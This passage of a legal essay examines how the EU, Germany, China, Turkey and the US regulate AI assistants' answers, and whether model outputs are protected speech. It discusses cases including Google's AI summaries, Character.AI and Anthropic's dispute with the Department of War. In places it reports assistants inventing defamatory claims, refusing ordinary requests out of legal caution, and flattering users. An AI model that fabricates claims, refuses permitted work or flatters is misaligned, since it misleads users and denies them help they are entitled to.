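Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found, such as redesigning a feature or testing an algorithm. Companies must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. A filter that blocked every question about candidates might reduce false election information, but OpenAI would have to weigh that benefit against the information voters would lose. The Commission's non-binding 2024 guidelines on elections are more specific. They recommend that generative AI services draw on official sources for voting information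 where possible, warn users about errors and direct them to the authorities.

None of this gives a political party a right to appear in ChatGPT's answers. If the farmers' party from the earlier example found that a filter was blocking its name, it could complain that OpenAI had not looked for such failures or had not fixed them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

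OpenAI must pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to data to study whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Other researchers have had difficulty getting access. According to PPC Land, applicants withdrew six of the eight requests for data that Germany's coordinator had received by the end of 2025.

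The duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, and Pinsent Masons gives January 2027. The public will wait longer to see the risk assessments, because companies need not publish them until after the first audit. The first companies the Commission designated had to assess their risks by August 2023 and published the results in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in spring 2028. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission took two years to fine the online shop Temu after designating it, and several national elections could take place in that time.

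### How much of ChatGPT is covered?

The 159.1 million people are users of ChatGPT's search function, counted over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). Many conversations never involve a search. If a voter asks which party would do most to lower rents, ChatGPT may check party websites or answer only from what it learned in training.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation decision does not appear to separate these functions. They think it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could count as one. That seems the better reading, because the same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched first. An assessment that covered only the choice of web pages would miss a slant the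 model acquired in training.

OpenAI could reply that the Act regulates intermediaries, services that help people reach other people's content. An answer that ChatGPT writes without drawing on a web page doesn't easily fit that description. The Commission has avoided the problem for now by relying on ChatGPT's ability to search.

### Two narrower EU laws

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains few rules about what an assistant may say on politics. Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Article 5 bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if it impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to disparage one party might count as deceptive. A regulator would still have to show that users made a decision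 they would not otherwise have made, and the covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this would be difficult.

The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. A campaign's persuasion bot could qualify, but a general-purpose assistant usually would not, because its developer does not intend it for that use.

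The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) comes closer to a positive obligation. Under Article 3, member states must ensure conditions that give people access to a plurality of editorially independent media. If assistants became the main route to news, a government could hardly ignore them, but the article does not specify what it should do. Article 18 gives media outlets some protection when a very large online platform plans to suspend or restrict their content. It does not mention search engines, so a newspaper that ChatGPT stopped citing could not rely on it.

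### Germany's rules on being found

German law goes further in regulating how news reaches people. The *Medienstaatsvertrag* (2020), a media treaty among the sixteen German states, regulates **media intermediaries** with more than a million monthly users in Germany. These are services, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a publication of their own.

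These companies must explain in plain language how they select, rank and present content, including a outline of how their algorithms work. They may not discriminate against journalistic content whose visibility they strongly influence. A company discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria without good reason, or systematically and unfairly obstructs particular journalistic content. The treaty doesn't require equal space for political views, so a small left-wing newspaper cannot demand as many links as a large conservative one.

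heise online's *AI Overviews* reported that two state media authorities had opened proceedings against Google and the AI search company Perplexity. On 14 July 2026, the authorities' joint licensing and supervision commission (ZAK) decided against both companies. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* describes these as the first German decisions to apply the treaty to AI search engines and chatbots.

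ZAK treated the companies as content providers, because their AI writes the answers, and as intermediaries, because the answers link to other people's work. In its view, Google had broken the transparency rules and had discriminated by placing its AI summaries above the ordinary results, which pushed links to journalism down the page. Perplexity had failed to appoint a representative in Germany and to publish the required information, but the regulators did not find that Perplexity had discriminated.

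The decisions took effect immediately, and the companies had a month to appeal. Google said it would appeal, according to *德國判 Google AI 概覽屬自有內容 歐盟恐改寫其 600 億美元搜尋業務* (葉, 2026).

The remedy of moving source links up the page may bring publishers few readers because, as The Decoder points out, people rarely click on the links once they think they have their answer. Jan Oster and Christoph Busch, law professors who wrote an opinion for the regulators, recommend a separate legal category for AI search with its own rules on media diversity.

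### Whose words are they?

ZAK's case against Google assumes that the AI summaries are Google's own content. Two German courts had just disagreed about that.

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled on 28 May for two publishing companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam". The AI summary for that search began with "Yes" and accused the business of dubious practices. It described subscription traps and linked the publishers to firms they had no connection with. Its first source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

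The judges held Google directly responsible because the AI's answer had its own wording and structure and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google objected that users could check the links. The judges replied that a false statement does not become lawful just because a reader could disprove it with further research, and they compared the summary to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article.

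The judges also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy, because no website had made the false claims and there was nobody else to sue. Google could in principle rely on its own freedom of expression, but the judges gave this little weight because an algorithm had produced the statements, which expressed nobody's convictions. The court issued an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported.

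Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. A perfume company had sued because AI answers listed cheap imitations of its brands. The Berlin judges said an ordinary user understands that the AI is summarising search results, so the feature only presents those results in a new format. They thought Google did not steer the content, which depended on what others had published and on the patterns the AI recognised.

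A higher court could uphold the results of both judgments, despite their apparent conflict. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the company had to show that Google had used its brand names in Google's own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also repeated comparisons that other websites had made, whereas the Munich summaries contained invented ones.

But the judges disagreed about how much control Google has. The Munich court said that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court said that Google had no influence on the choice of sources. The Berlin view is hard to accept as a general description of AI search, because developers decide how their systems search and which results the systems prefer, even if they never pick a page by hand.

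If the Berlin view prevailed, Google could argue that it had only changed the format of its results, which would weaken the finding of discrimination. The transparency finding should hold either way, because Google still chooses which links to show.

The German decisions are also hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's designation. Under the Digital Services Act, intermediaries are generally not liable for other people's unlawful content until they know about it. The Munich judges and the regulators denied Google this protection because it had produced the content itself, but the Commission classed ChatGPT as an intermediary. Both positions can be right if a service passes on some content from others and generates the rest, but nobody has yet worked out which parts of an AI answer belong in each category.

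### China's rules for answers

China regulates what AI assistants may say. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The measures also ban material that many democracies restrict, such as incitement to ethnic hatred.

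Like the Munich court, the Chinese measures treat the provider as the producer of what its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model (for example, through further training) and report the content to the authorities. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm.

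In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document describing how it expects companies to test whether their models follow the content rules. A company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so to pass, the model has to discuss these subjects within the content rules rather than avoid politics.

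### Blocking and buying

In July 2025 Grok, which replies publicly to users on X, posted insults about Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked, though people in Turkey could still use Grok.

Turkey restricted an AI assistant under its law against insulting the president, a crime that carries up to four years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Turkey over this offence in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) and told it to bring the law into line with Article 10.

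A court can block individual Grok posts only because they are public. To stop answers given in private conversations, a government would have to block the whole service or get the company to change the model.

In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness when people ask for facts and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

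The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the dogma it opposes, and gives no example from the political right. But its enforcement is fairly mild. Companies can comply by disclosing their system instructions, specifications or test results, and the order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights. A company that breaks the terms may lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

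These three methods restrict different groups. General regulation, such as the Digital Services Act or the Chinese measures, binds companies whether or not they sell to the government. Blocking directly restricts users, who lose access to information. A procurement rule binds only companies that want the contract, and a government is entitled to some say over the tools its own staff use. However, a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government. A condition written for federal offices could then change what the public reads, although in the order the government expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market.

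### Could a duty to protect debate become a pretext?

A government that decides when public debate needs protection also takes part in that debate. A president who dislikes an assistant's answers could call them manipulation and make a human rights argument for changing them, much as Venezuela invoked pluralism when it took Radio Caracas Televisión off the air.

A government might not need to order a developer to make its assistant avoid politics. The developer could do so out of caution about legal risk, which the Oversight Board suggested as a possible cause of the refusals it found, and users might not know that a government was the reason.

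In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, wrote to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. He reminded Musk of X's duties under the Act and of the risk of amplifying harmful content. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. The letter is a warning for Europe because, whatever Breton intended, a politician with influence over enforcement used the Act to comment on a conversation with a presidential candidate before it took place.

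Defenders of regulation answer that the law can keep such powers away from politicians by giving them to independent regulators. It can require those regulators to publish their reasons and let courts review their decisions. It can also set rules for how companies test, explain and correct their assistants without dictating which views to express. Existing measures show that some of these safeguards are much more effective than others.

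It seems to help when regulators are independent of the state. German constitutional law keeps broadcasting supervision at a distance from the state, and private broadcasters want the same for AI. In comments quoted by the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the office of that state's premier, a private radio association welcomed giving media questions under the AI Act to authorities independent of the state. The European Commission is less independent. Its members are politicians nominated by governments, and it both proposes digital laws and enforces this one. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads enforcement of the Chinese measures, has no independence from the government or the ruling party.

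Published reasons let a company and its users challenge a decision, but they do not make it fair. China's rules and the American order are public, but outsiders would need the reasons in individual cases, such as why a regulator asked for a particular change to a model.

Judicial review is not always a reliable safeguard. A judge approved the Turkish blocking order, but was applying a law that punishes insults to the president. Courts can do more where the underlying law protects expression. Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando both challenged their designations under the Digital Services Act before the EU's General Court. Both lost, but each got a reasoned judgment from a court that the Commission does not control. Companies may also have to comply before a court rules. Google had to comply with the German decision while it prepared its appeal, unless a court suspended the decision.

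The distinction between procedure and viewpoint is the most useful of the four, though procedures can also serve viewpoint rules. The Chinese measures require assessments, registration and complaint systems, which support content rules that protect the state from criticism. A company must complete some of these procedures before it can offer its service. By contrast, OpenAI did not need the Commission's approval to launch ChatGPT, and Article 34 does not list political opinions it must avoid. The American order contains both kinds of rule, since disclosure is procedural but singling out DEI targets a viewpoint.

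The objection is somewhat weaker because China and Turkey already had laws on subversion and insult, so they did not need a duty to protect debate. Rejecting such a duty elsewhere would not have stopped them. Rejecting one could still matter in a country whose courts would strike down open censorship but might accept a measure presented as protecting pluralism.

The Digital Services Act is most open to the objection where its wording is vaguest. It does not define "civic discourse" or specify what counts as a negative effect on it. The Commission could respond to OpenAI's first assessment by asking for better tests and clearer explanations of refusals, which would keep the Act largely procedural. But if the Commission asks for a different answer about migration, it will be regulating a viewpoint without any change to the law's text.

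## Do developers have a right to decide what their models say?

If the European Commission asked OpenAI to change its assistant's answer about migration, OpenAI would probably object that the answer is the company's own speech. Governments have to justify restrictions on speech under free expression law, but they usually need only a sensible reason to set rules for a product, such as the brakes on a car. How far a state may regulate AI assistants therefore depends partly on whether their answers are more like speech or more like a product.

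A developer might claim protection for several different things:

- **Public statements.** A chief executive who publishes an essay about surveillance is speaking in the ordinary way, and so is the company that publishes it.
- **Policies and design choices.** A developer decides, for example, that its assistant will not recommend a candidate, and then trains it accordingly.
- **Individual outputs.** These are the words on the user's screen. Usually nobody at the company has read them.
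- **Users' interest in receiving outputs.** A voter may have a right to read an answer that nobody wrote.

A law can affect one of these and leave the others alone. A ban on answers that insult the king would restrict the model's outputs and people's access to them. A duty to publish a summary of the training data would not change the model's answers, but it would be compelled speech, because the state would be making the company say something.

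### Who is speaking when a model answers?

Two examples help compare the theories. In one, a developer has a written rule that its assistant must not help ridicule heads of state, and the assistant refuses to write the Vienna student's pamphlet about the king of Thailand. In the other, a voter asks what a farmers' party would do about pensions, and the assistant invents a plan to abolish them. Nobody at the company foresaw that answer or agrees with it.

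Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that American law should generally protect what models write. They accepted that a program has no constitutional rights, but argued that the company that created it and the people who use it do, and that the users' rights are probably more important. Users have a right to listen and a right to speak, for instance by having a model draft a letter to a newspaper. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, also supports protecting what models write.

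American courts already protect listeners in some cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign mail it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court ruled that the law burdened the addressees' rights, regardless of what rights the foreign senders had.

The developer's right supports the refusal to write the pamphlet, because someone at the company decided that it would not help ridicule heads of state, much as a publisher decides to turn down a book. The user's right to listen gives the refusal little support, because the student wants the pamphlet and the refusal leaves her with nothing to read. If a legislature banned such refusals, her interest as a listener would favour the ban.

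The developer's claim is weak in the case of the invented pension plan, because the company never meant to say that. The voter still has an interest in reading answers that no official has approved in advance, but that interest is slight when the answer is false. The party could still sue for defamation, as it could if a person had made up the plan.

Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a model answers, nobody with free speech rights is communicating anything. Developers build these systems to produce almost any text, including much that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. He compares the developer to a parent, who isn't the one speaking when their child talks. He doesn't consider the user the speaker either, because someone who asks a question isn't expressing the answer.

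Salib still allows outputs some protection. The First Amendment also covers activities and tools that make speech possible, such as listening and loudspeakers, though courts let governments regulate those more easily than speech itself.

His argument fits the pension plan well. The pamphlet is harder for him, because the company had a definite idea and the refusal carries it out. He could answer that the company's written policy expresses the idea and the refusal only applies it. But a newspaper that rejects an article is also applying a policy, and courts protect both its choice of what to print and its right to describe that choice.

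In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach a conclusion close to Salib's with a different argument. They propose that words are a speaker's own only if he knows what he has said when he says it, which developers of machine-learning systems can't know. Under this test, a refusal that the company wrote in advance and displays word for word would be its speech, but one the model composes would not, even if both meant the same to the student. The test seems too strict for older media. A radio station does not know what a guest on a live programme will say, but inviting the guest is still an editorial choice.

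Other scholars think no single answer will work. Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, in *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), point out that different areas of law have different purposes. Free speech law largely serves to prevent government censorship, and defamation law serves to repair reputations, so the same sentence can raise a different question in each.

Under this approach, a developer ordered by a state to drop the rule about heads of state could claim the refusal as its own expression. The farmers' party could also hold the company responsible for the pension plan, even though the plan was never the company's opinion. The Munich judges took roughly this approach to Google's AI summaries when they held Google liable for the false claims but gave little weight to its freedom of expression. A car maker is likewise responsible for brakes that fail, even though it expresses nothing through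 them, but developers may still consider such treatment unfair.

The contextual view is the most convincing of these because it can treat a deliberate policy differently from a random error. Its drawback is that neither a company nor a legislature that wants to write a rule can tell in advance how much protection the company has.

### Why companies have rights under the European Convention

Most newspapers, publishers and broadcasters are companies, so if only individuals had a right to free expression, a state could restrict the press by acting against the company instead of the journalist. The Strasbourg court has also protected companies that have nothing to do with journalism. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a firm that sold home electronics wanted to show visitors to a trade fair a Soviet television programme, received by satellite dish. The Swiss authorities refused to allow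 this without Soviet consent. The Court found a violation of Article 10 and held that the firm was protected despite its legal form and commercial purpose. It also held that the article protects the means of sending and receiving information as well as the content.

A developer does not have to show that it is a media company, and it can argue that an assistant is at least a means of receiving information.

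Commercial speech nevertheless gets less protection. The leading case is *markt intern Verlag GmbH and Klaus Beermann v. Germany* (1989). A bulletin for small retailers had reported that a mail-order beauty club failed to refund a customer, and it asked readers about their own experiences. The German courts treated the statements as unfair competition and prohibited the publisher from repeating them. The judges of the European Court of Human Rights split nine to nine, and their president's casting vote decided the case for Germany.

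The judges who found no violation reasoned that competition law is complicated and changes constantly, so national authorities need a wide margin of appreciation. Even a true report about a business can mislead customers if it presents an isolated incident as typical. Advertising aims at a sale, and its main value to the public is helping people choose what to buy. Requiring accuracy from advertisers therefore puts public debate at less risk than requiring it from political speakers.

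States have less room to restrict speech when the speaker is contributing to a debate of general interest. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), Swiss courts had prohibited a scientist from saying that microwaved food was a danger to health, after the manufacturers' association sued him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor because he was taking part in a discussion about public health, even though his claims could hurt sales.

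The protection a developer can expect depends largely on what an answer is about. If an assistant recommends a brand of toothpaste, especially if the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation, the developer could expect only the weaker protection given to commercial speech. An answer about migration does not become an advertisement just because the developer charges for a subscription, any more than an editorial becomes one because the newspaper is sold.

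### An order to carry a television channel

The closest European ruling, *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), concerns YouTube. The Russian authorities had fined Google for failing to remove videos that criticised the government, including some about the war in Ukraine. Google had also closed the account of Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under American sanctions. A Russian court ordered Google to restore the account and imposed a daily penalty that doubled every week.

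The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Article 10. It treated both the order to carry Tsargrad and the orders to remove videos as restrictions on Google's own freedom of expression. It found the penalties for refusing to restore the account grossly disproportionate.

The *Google* case helps developers considerably. Google had a right of its own in deciding whether to host videos it had not made. A developer whose assistant searches the web and picks publishers to quote selects at least as much as YouTube does. If a government ordered the developer to quote a particular broadcaster, the developer could cite *Google* to argue that the government must justify the order.

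The facts were extreme, though. A penalty that doubles every week soon exceeds what any company could pay, so the judges did not have to say how they would treat a modest fine, or an order made by an independent regulator for a good reason. The case shows that an order to carry content needs a justification under Article 10, but it does not rule one out.

### Four criteria for expression made with AI

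*Google* was about films that people had made. For text that a model generates, the Council of Europe's guidance note describes it as "still debated" whether Article 10 gives the same protection, with the same limits, as it gives human expression. The drafters suggest taking four criteria into account:

1. **Human agency.** Did an individual direct the expression, or did a system produce it partly or wholly automatically?
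2. **Design choices.** How did the developers build, train and test the system, why did they do it that way, and what did they intend and cause for freedom of expression?
3. **The substance of the human message.** What is the person actually conveying, given that the output also draws on other people's earlier expression?
4. **Input and output.** How far does the text reflect, transform or depart from what the user intended?

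If the student had written her own pamphlet and asked an assistant to shorten it, the shortened version would have a strong claim to protection. Thousands of comments that an AI agent posted without supervision would have a much weaker claim. In cases between these two, the criteria can conflict. A person who types one line and receives three pages has directed the work, but hardly any of the wording or argument is hers. The drafters do not say which criterion should prevail in such cases.

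Three of the four are mainly about the user. Only the one on design deals directly with the developer, and it would favour the refusal that followed a considered policy over the pension plan that nobody intended. It also gives developers a reason to record their reasons when they adopt a rule, because a company with that record will find it easier to call the rule an editorial choice than one that learns of its assistant's refusals from press reports.

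### Can there be speech without a speaker?

Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, thinks looking for a speaker is a mistake. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) contrasts free expression with copyright. Copyright law has always required a human author, so it is hard to apply to a picture that no person made. Free expression also protects the right to receive information, which gives courts a reason to protect a text regardless of what produced it.

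He goes through the usual reasons for protecting speech, which are that it helps people fulfil themselves, serves democracy and advances the search for truth. In his view, none of these inherently rules out protecting a machine's speech, though they may support it only weakly. Another reason is distrust of governments that control what people may say and hear, which applies as strongly to a chatbot's answer as to a human's. A law that prohibited AI models from criticising the president would be censorship even if Salib is right that nobody is communicating.

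Bassini observes that only American scholars had examined algorithmic speech specifically, although European courts had already faced early versions of the problem. In 2013 France's highest court gave two diverging judgments on search engines' autocomplete suggestions.

His argument is strong against censorship, but it gives developers less protection than they might want. If an answer is protected because people want to read it, the developer is defending its customers' right, not its own. A rule that gave readers more information, such as a duty to explain refusals, might then serve the same interest as the protection. German judges reason similarly when they treat broadcasting as a freedom that serves the public. A developer that wants to resist disclosure rules needs a right of its own, which it can base more easily on its policies than on its assistant's answers.

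### The open question in *Moody v. NetChoice*

American courts have been considering a similar right for two decades. Bassini cites two federal cases, from 2003 and 2007, in which judges applied free speech rights to Google's search service. In the 2003 case, a company complained that Google had lowered its ranking, and the judge held that the ranking was Google's opinion.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered two state laws regulating social media. Florida and Texas had passed them to counter what their politicians regarded as discrimination against conservatives. Texas prohibited the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law, among other things, restricted the platforms' power to ban political candidates. One federal appeals court had upheld the Texas law, and another had blocked most of Florida's.

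The Supreme Court set aside both decisions because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages and payment services. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed such as Facebook's. A platform that leaves out or demotes posts under its own content rules makes an expressive choice, like an editor who compiles an anthology. A state may not override that choice to produce a better balance of views.

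Kagan said in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms give users what their behaviour suggests they want, without applying any standards of the platform's own. Several justices had wider doubts about AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was not sure that a human being with First Amendment rights makes the choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to decide which posts those are. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, asked whether a decision is expressive if even the programmers do not understand why the algorithm made it.

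*Moody* protects the pamphlet refusal better than the pension plan response. A written rule about heads of state is the kind of content standard the majority had in mind, although Barrett's doubt would remain if the developer had only told the model to avoid "disrespect". The pension plan response does not follow from any standard. A sycophantic assistant comes closest to the feeds in Kagan's footnote, so the company might have the least protection for sycophancy, the behaviour its critics most dislike.

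### A chatbot and a death in Florida

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) produced the first American ruling to directly address a chatbot's outputs. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. She sued the company for negligence and for selling a defective product, among other claims. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the conversations.

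In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its app to video games and other expressive media, but she thought it had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

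The judge left the question open until the court had more facts, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision.

### Two cases brought by xAI

Musk's company xAI has challenged state laws that affect assistants at earlier stages. In *xAI v. Bonta*, it objects to a California law that requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge declined to suspend the law, and xAI appealed.

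*xAI v. Bonta* is a compelled speech case, and none of Grok's answers are at stake. American courts usually examine compelled speech closely, but they are more lenient when a business has to give customers plain facts about what it sells. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in the case in July 2026. According to its *xAI v. Bonta* page, the institute urged the appeals court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate. It argued that California wants to inform users and does not seem to burden xAI unduly.

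That seems right for basic facts, such as whether a developer used licensed material. It is less clearly right if a state asks a company to describe its model's political bias, because the company would have to adopt a disputed standard to answer. The parties were still exchanging briefs in the summer of 2026.

The other case, *xAI v. Weiser*, might have tested whether design choices are protected speech. In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers of AI used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argued that the law would force it to build the state's opinions into Grok. The court stayed the case, and Colorado then replaced the law, so no judge ruled on the argument. It would have been difficult to decide. Anti-discrimination law limits how businesses make decisions, and they normally can't escape it by calling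 their decisions expressive. But a general assistant that also discusses discrimination with the public is harder to separate from speech than a program that only scores loan applications.

### What Anthropic won

Anthropic's dispute with the American military has produced the most closely watched rulings so far. The judges decided a narrower question than whether a company has a right to control its model, though people have described the case as being about that right.

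US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

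The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A few days later he formally designated it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had done something the Constitution protects, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless, and Lin found that it had failed to prove this.

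**Public criticism.** Lin was clear that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it told the department, "privately and publicly", what its red lines were and gave its practical and moral reasons for them. The government had argued that nothing said in connection with contract talks could count as protected speech. Lin disagreed because the talks raised the question of how the government should use advanced AI, which is of great public concern.

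Lin did not hold that Anthropic had a constitutional right to impose its two usage restrictions. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she left the department free to end its contracts lawfully. On the government's version of Claude, the restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the department was using the model.

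The order describes how Anthropic trains Claude and how safeguards on the commercial version can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Lin used those facts to assess whether the company was a security risk. She did not decide whether training a model to refuse something is expression. Anthropic had also argued that the government discriminated against it because of the content and viewpoint of its speech, but Lin left those arguments undecided in a footnote.

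The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, interprets the order the same way. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the result but noted that the court had not settled whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

### What Anthropic lost

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, may review decisions made under it. That court ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026.

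The appeals court agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The department knew this and still included the company in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. Officials acted only when negotiations failed, so Katsas concluded that they excluded Anthropic because it had refused a contract term.

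Lin had read much the same history in the opposite way. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. Nobody at the department mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The later memorandum justifying the designation included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

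Katsas gives a good explanation of why the department stopped buying from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain well why agencies with no role in national security also had to stop, or why a contractor could not deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. The rulings conflict about the government's motive, but they are also partly about different acts. The appeals court reviewed only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin also reviewed the wider measures.

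The appeals court also noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas counted the restrictions in favour of the department's finding of a security risk, so he was treating refusals as a feature of a product that a customer may decline to buy.

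That does not settle whether a legislature may prohibit the same refusals in assistants sold to the public. American courts give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer or an employer than when it makes rules for everybody. Lin held that the government was no longer acting as just a customer in its measures against Anthropic, because they went far beyond ending a contract and were meant to make a public example of the company. A law about what assistants must answer would be a rule for everybody, so the government would not have a customer's latitude.

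Both rulings could still be overturned. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington on 13 October to rehear its case, which was still ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against a preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

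Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the First Amendment. If the full court rehears the case and agrees with her, Anthropic could win without any judge having decided whether a model's refusals are its developer's speech.

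## Which duties would collide with developers' rights?

Courts have not settled how much protection a model's answers deserve, but a legislature can still estimate which rules a developer could successfully challenge. A challenge is more likely to succeed the more directly a rule controls what the assistant says. A duty to support the government's position on migration would therefore be at greater risk than a duty to publish a refusal policy, which would leave the assistant's answers unchanged, because it would replace the company's answer with the state's.

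The table ranks eight possible duties from least to most intrusive. The last two columns are predictions, because courts have tested very few of these rules on AI assistants.

| Duty | Whose right it limits | Public interest | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose policies and refusals | Developer's right not to speak | Users can judge an assistant and switch | Likely to survive | Likely to survive for plain facts |
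| Assess risks and give researchers data | Developer's right not to speak, and its trade secrets | Evidence of hidden slant | Likely to survive | Doubtful if companies must publish opinions on disputed subjects |
| Let users switch and take their data | Developer's business freedom | Real alternatives | Likely to survive | Likely to survive |
| Treat news sources fairly | Developer's choice of sources | Pluralism | Likely to survive if it bars only arbitrary treatment | Doubtful |
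| Correct false statements | Developer's control of its answers | Reputation and accurate information | Likely to survive | Safest after a court has found defamation |
| Stop discriminatory refusals | Developer's choice of what to help with | Equal access | Strong for bias against users, uncertain for bias against views | Similar for users, likely to fail for views |
| Present balanced views | Developer's editorial judgement | Informed voters | Possible if narrow | Likely to fail |
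| Express or avoid a viewpoint | Developer's and users' expression | Depends on the viewpoint | Likely to fail outside narrow categories such as incitement to hatred | Likely to fail outside narrow categories such as incitement to violence |

Portability ranks below disclosure because it changes the product, although it hardly affects speech. European data protection law already lets people take with them the personal data they have given a company. The Council of Europe's drafters note that users' conversations help established companies improve their products, which attract more users. Portability could therefore help newcomers, but a chat history may contain other people's secrets.

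### Facts and opinions about a product

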